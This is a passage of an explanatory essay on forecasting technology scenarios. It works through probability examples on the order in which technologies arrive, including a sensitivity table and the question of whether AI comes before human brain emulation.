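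Even inventors find it hard to predict how people will use their inventions. In 1878 Thomas Edison listed possible uses for his new phonograph and put dictation and letter writing first. Music was further down the list, but it became the industry's main business. The properties a forecaster might have compared, such as the machine's cost or sound quality, were compatible with either use.

### What a comparison can do for a scenario

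Comparing technologies can rule out some scenarios. Suppose a forecaster gives technologies A, B and C probabilities of 45, 35 and 20 per cent of arriving first, and then learns that B can't work without A. Every scenario in which B arrives first is now impossible. If nothing else changes, A's chance rises to 69 per cent and C's to 31. Events can also rule out scenarios. AI systems already write a great deal of useful software, so nobody needs to consider scenarios in which emulated programmers build the first AI that can write useful software.

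It can also rank scenarios that differ only in the order in which technologies arrive. For example, A might arrive before B in one scenario and after B in another. If A has a 70 per cent chance of arriving first, and everything that follows is equally likely in both scenarios, the first scenario is more than twice as likely as the second.

The more likely order gives the more probable scenario only if everything else is equally likely under both orders. The order of technologies usually matters because they influence each other, and that influence tends to make the later steps more likely after one order than after the other. Suppose A has a 70 per cent chance of coming first and B has a 30 per cent chance, but the rest of the story has a 20 per cent chance if A comes first and a 60 per cent chance if B does. The scenario with A first then has a probability of 0.7 × 0.2, or 14 per cent. The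 one with B first has a probability of 0.3 × 0.6, or 18 per cent, so it is more probable even though B is less likely to come first.

Perhaps the best use of a comparison is to find out which uncertainty matters most. In the scenario with three steps, the probability of the whole was 14 per cent. If the forecaster varies one step at a time over the ranges given earlier, the result is:

| Step | Range for the step | Resulting range for the scenario |
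|---|---|---|
| A arrives first | 0.6–0.8 | 12–16% |
| A speeds up B within ten years | 0.3–0.7 | 8–20% |
| People use B as described | 0.2–0.6 | 7–21% |

Better evidence about the order would move the answer by at most two points either way, while better evidence about how people will use B could move it by as much as seven. This result depends on the ranges, which are judgements, and the order would matter more in a scenario where it was less certain.

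If the expected gap is 40 years, as assumed earlier, AI has about a 99 per cent chance of coming before human brain emulation, so further work on their order can add almost nothing to a scenario about both. A forecaster would learn more by studying how much AI shortens the slow steps in brain research, and what anyone would do with an emulation once AI could already do the same work.
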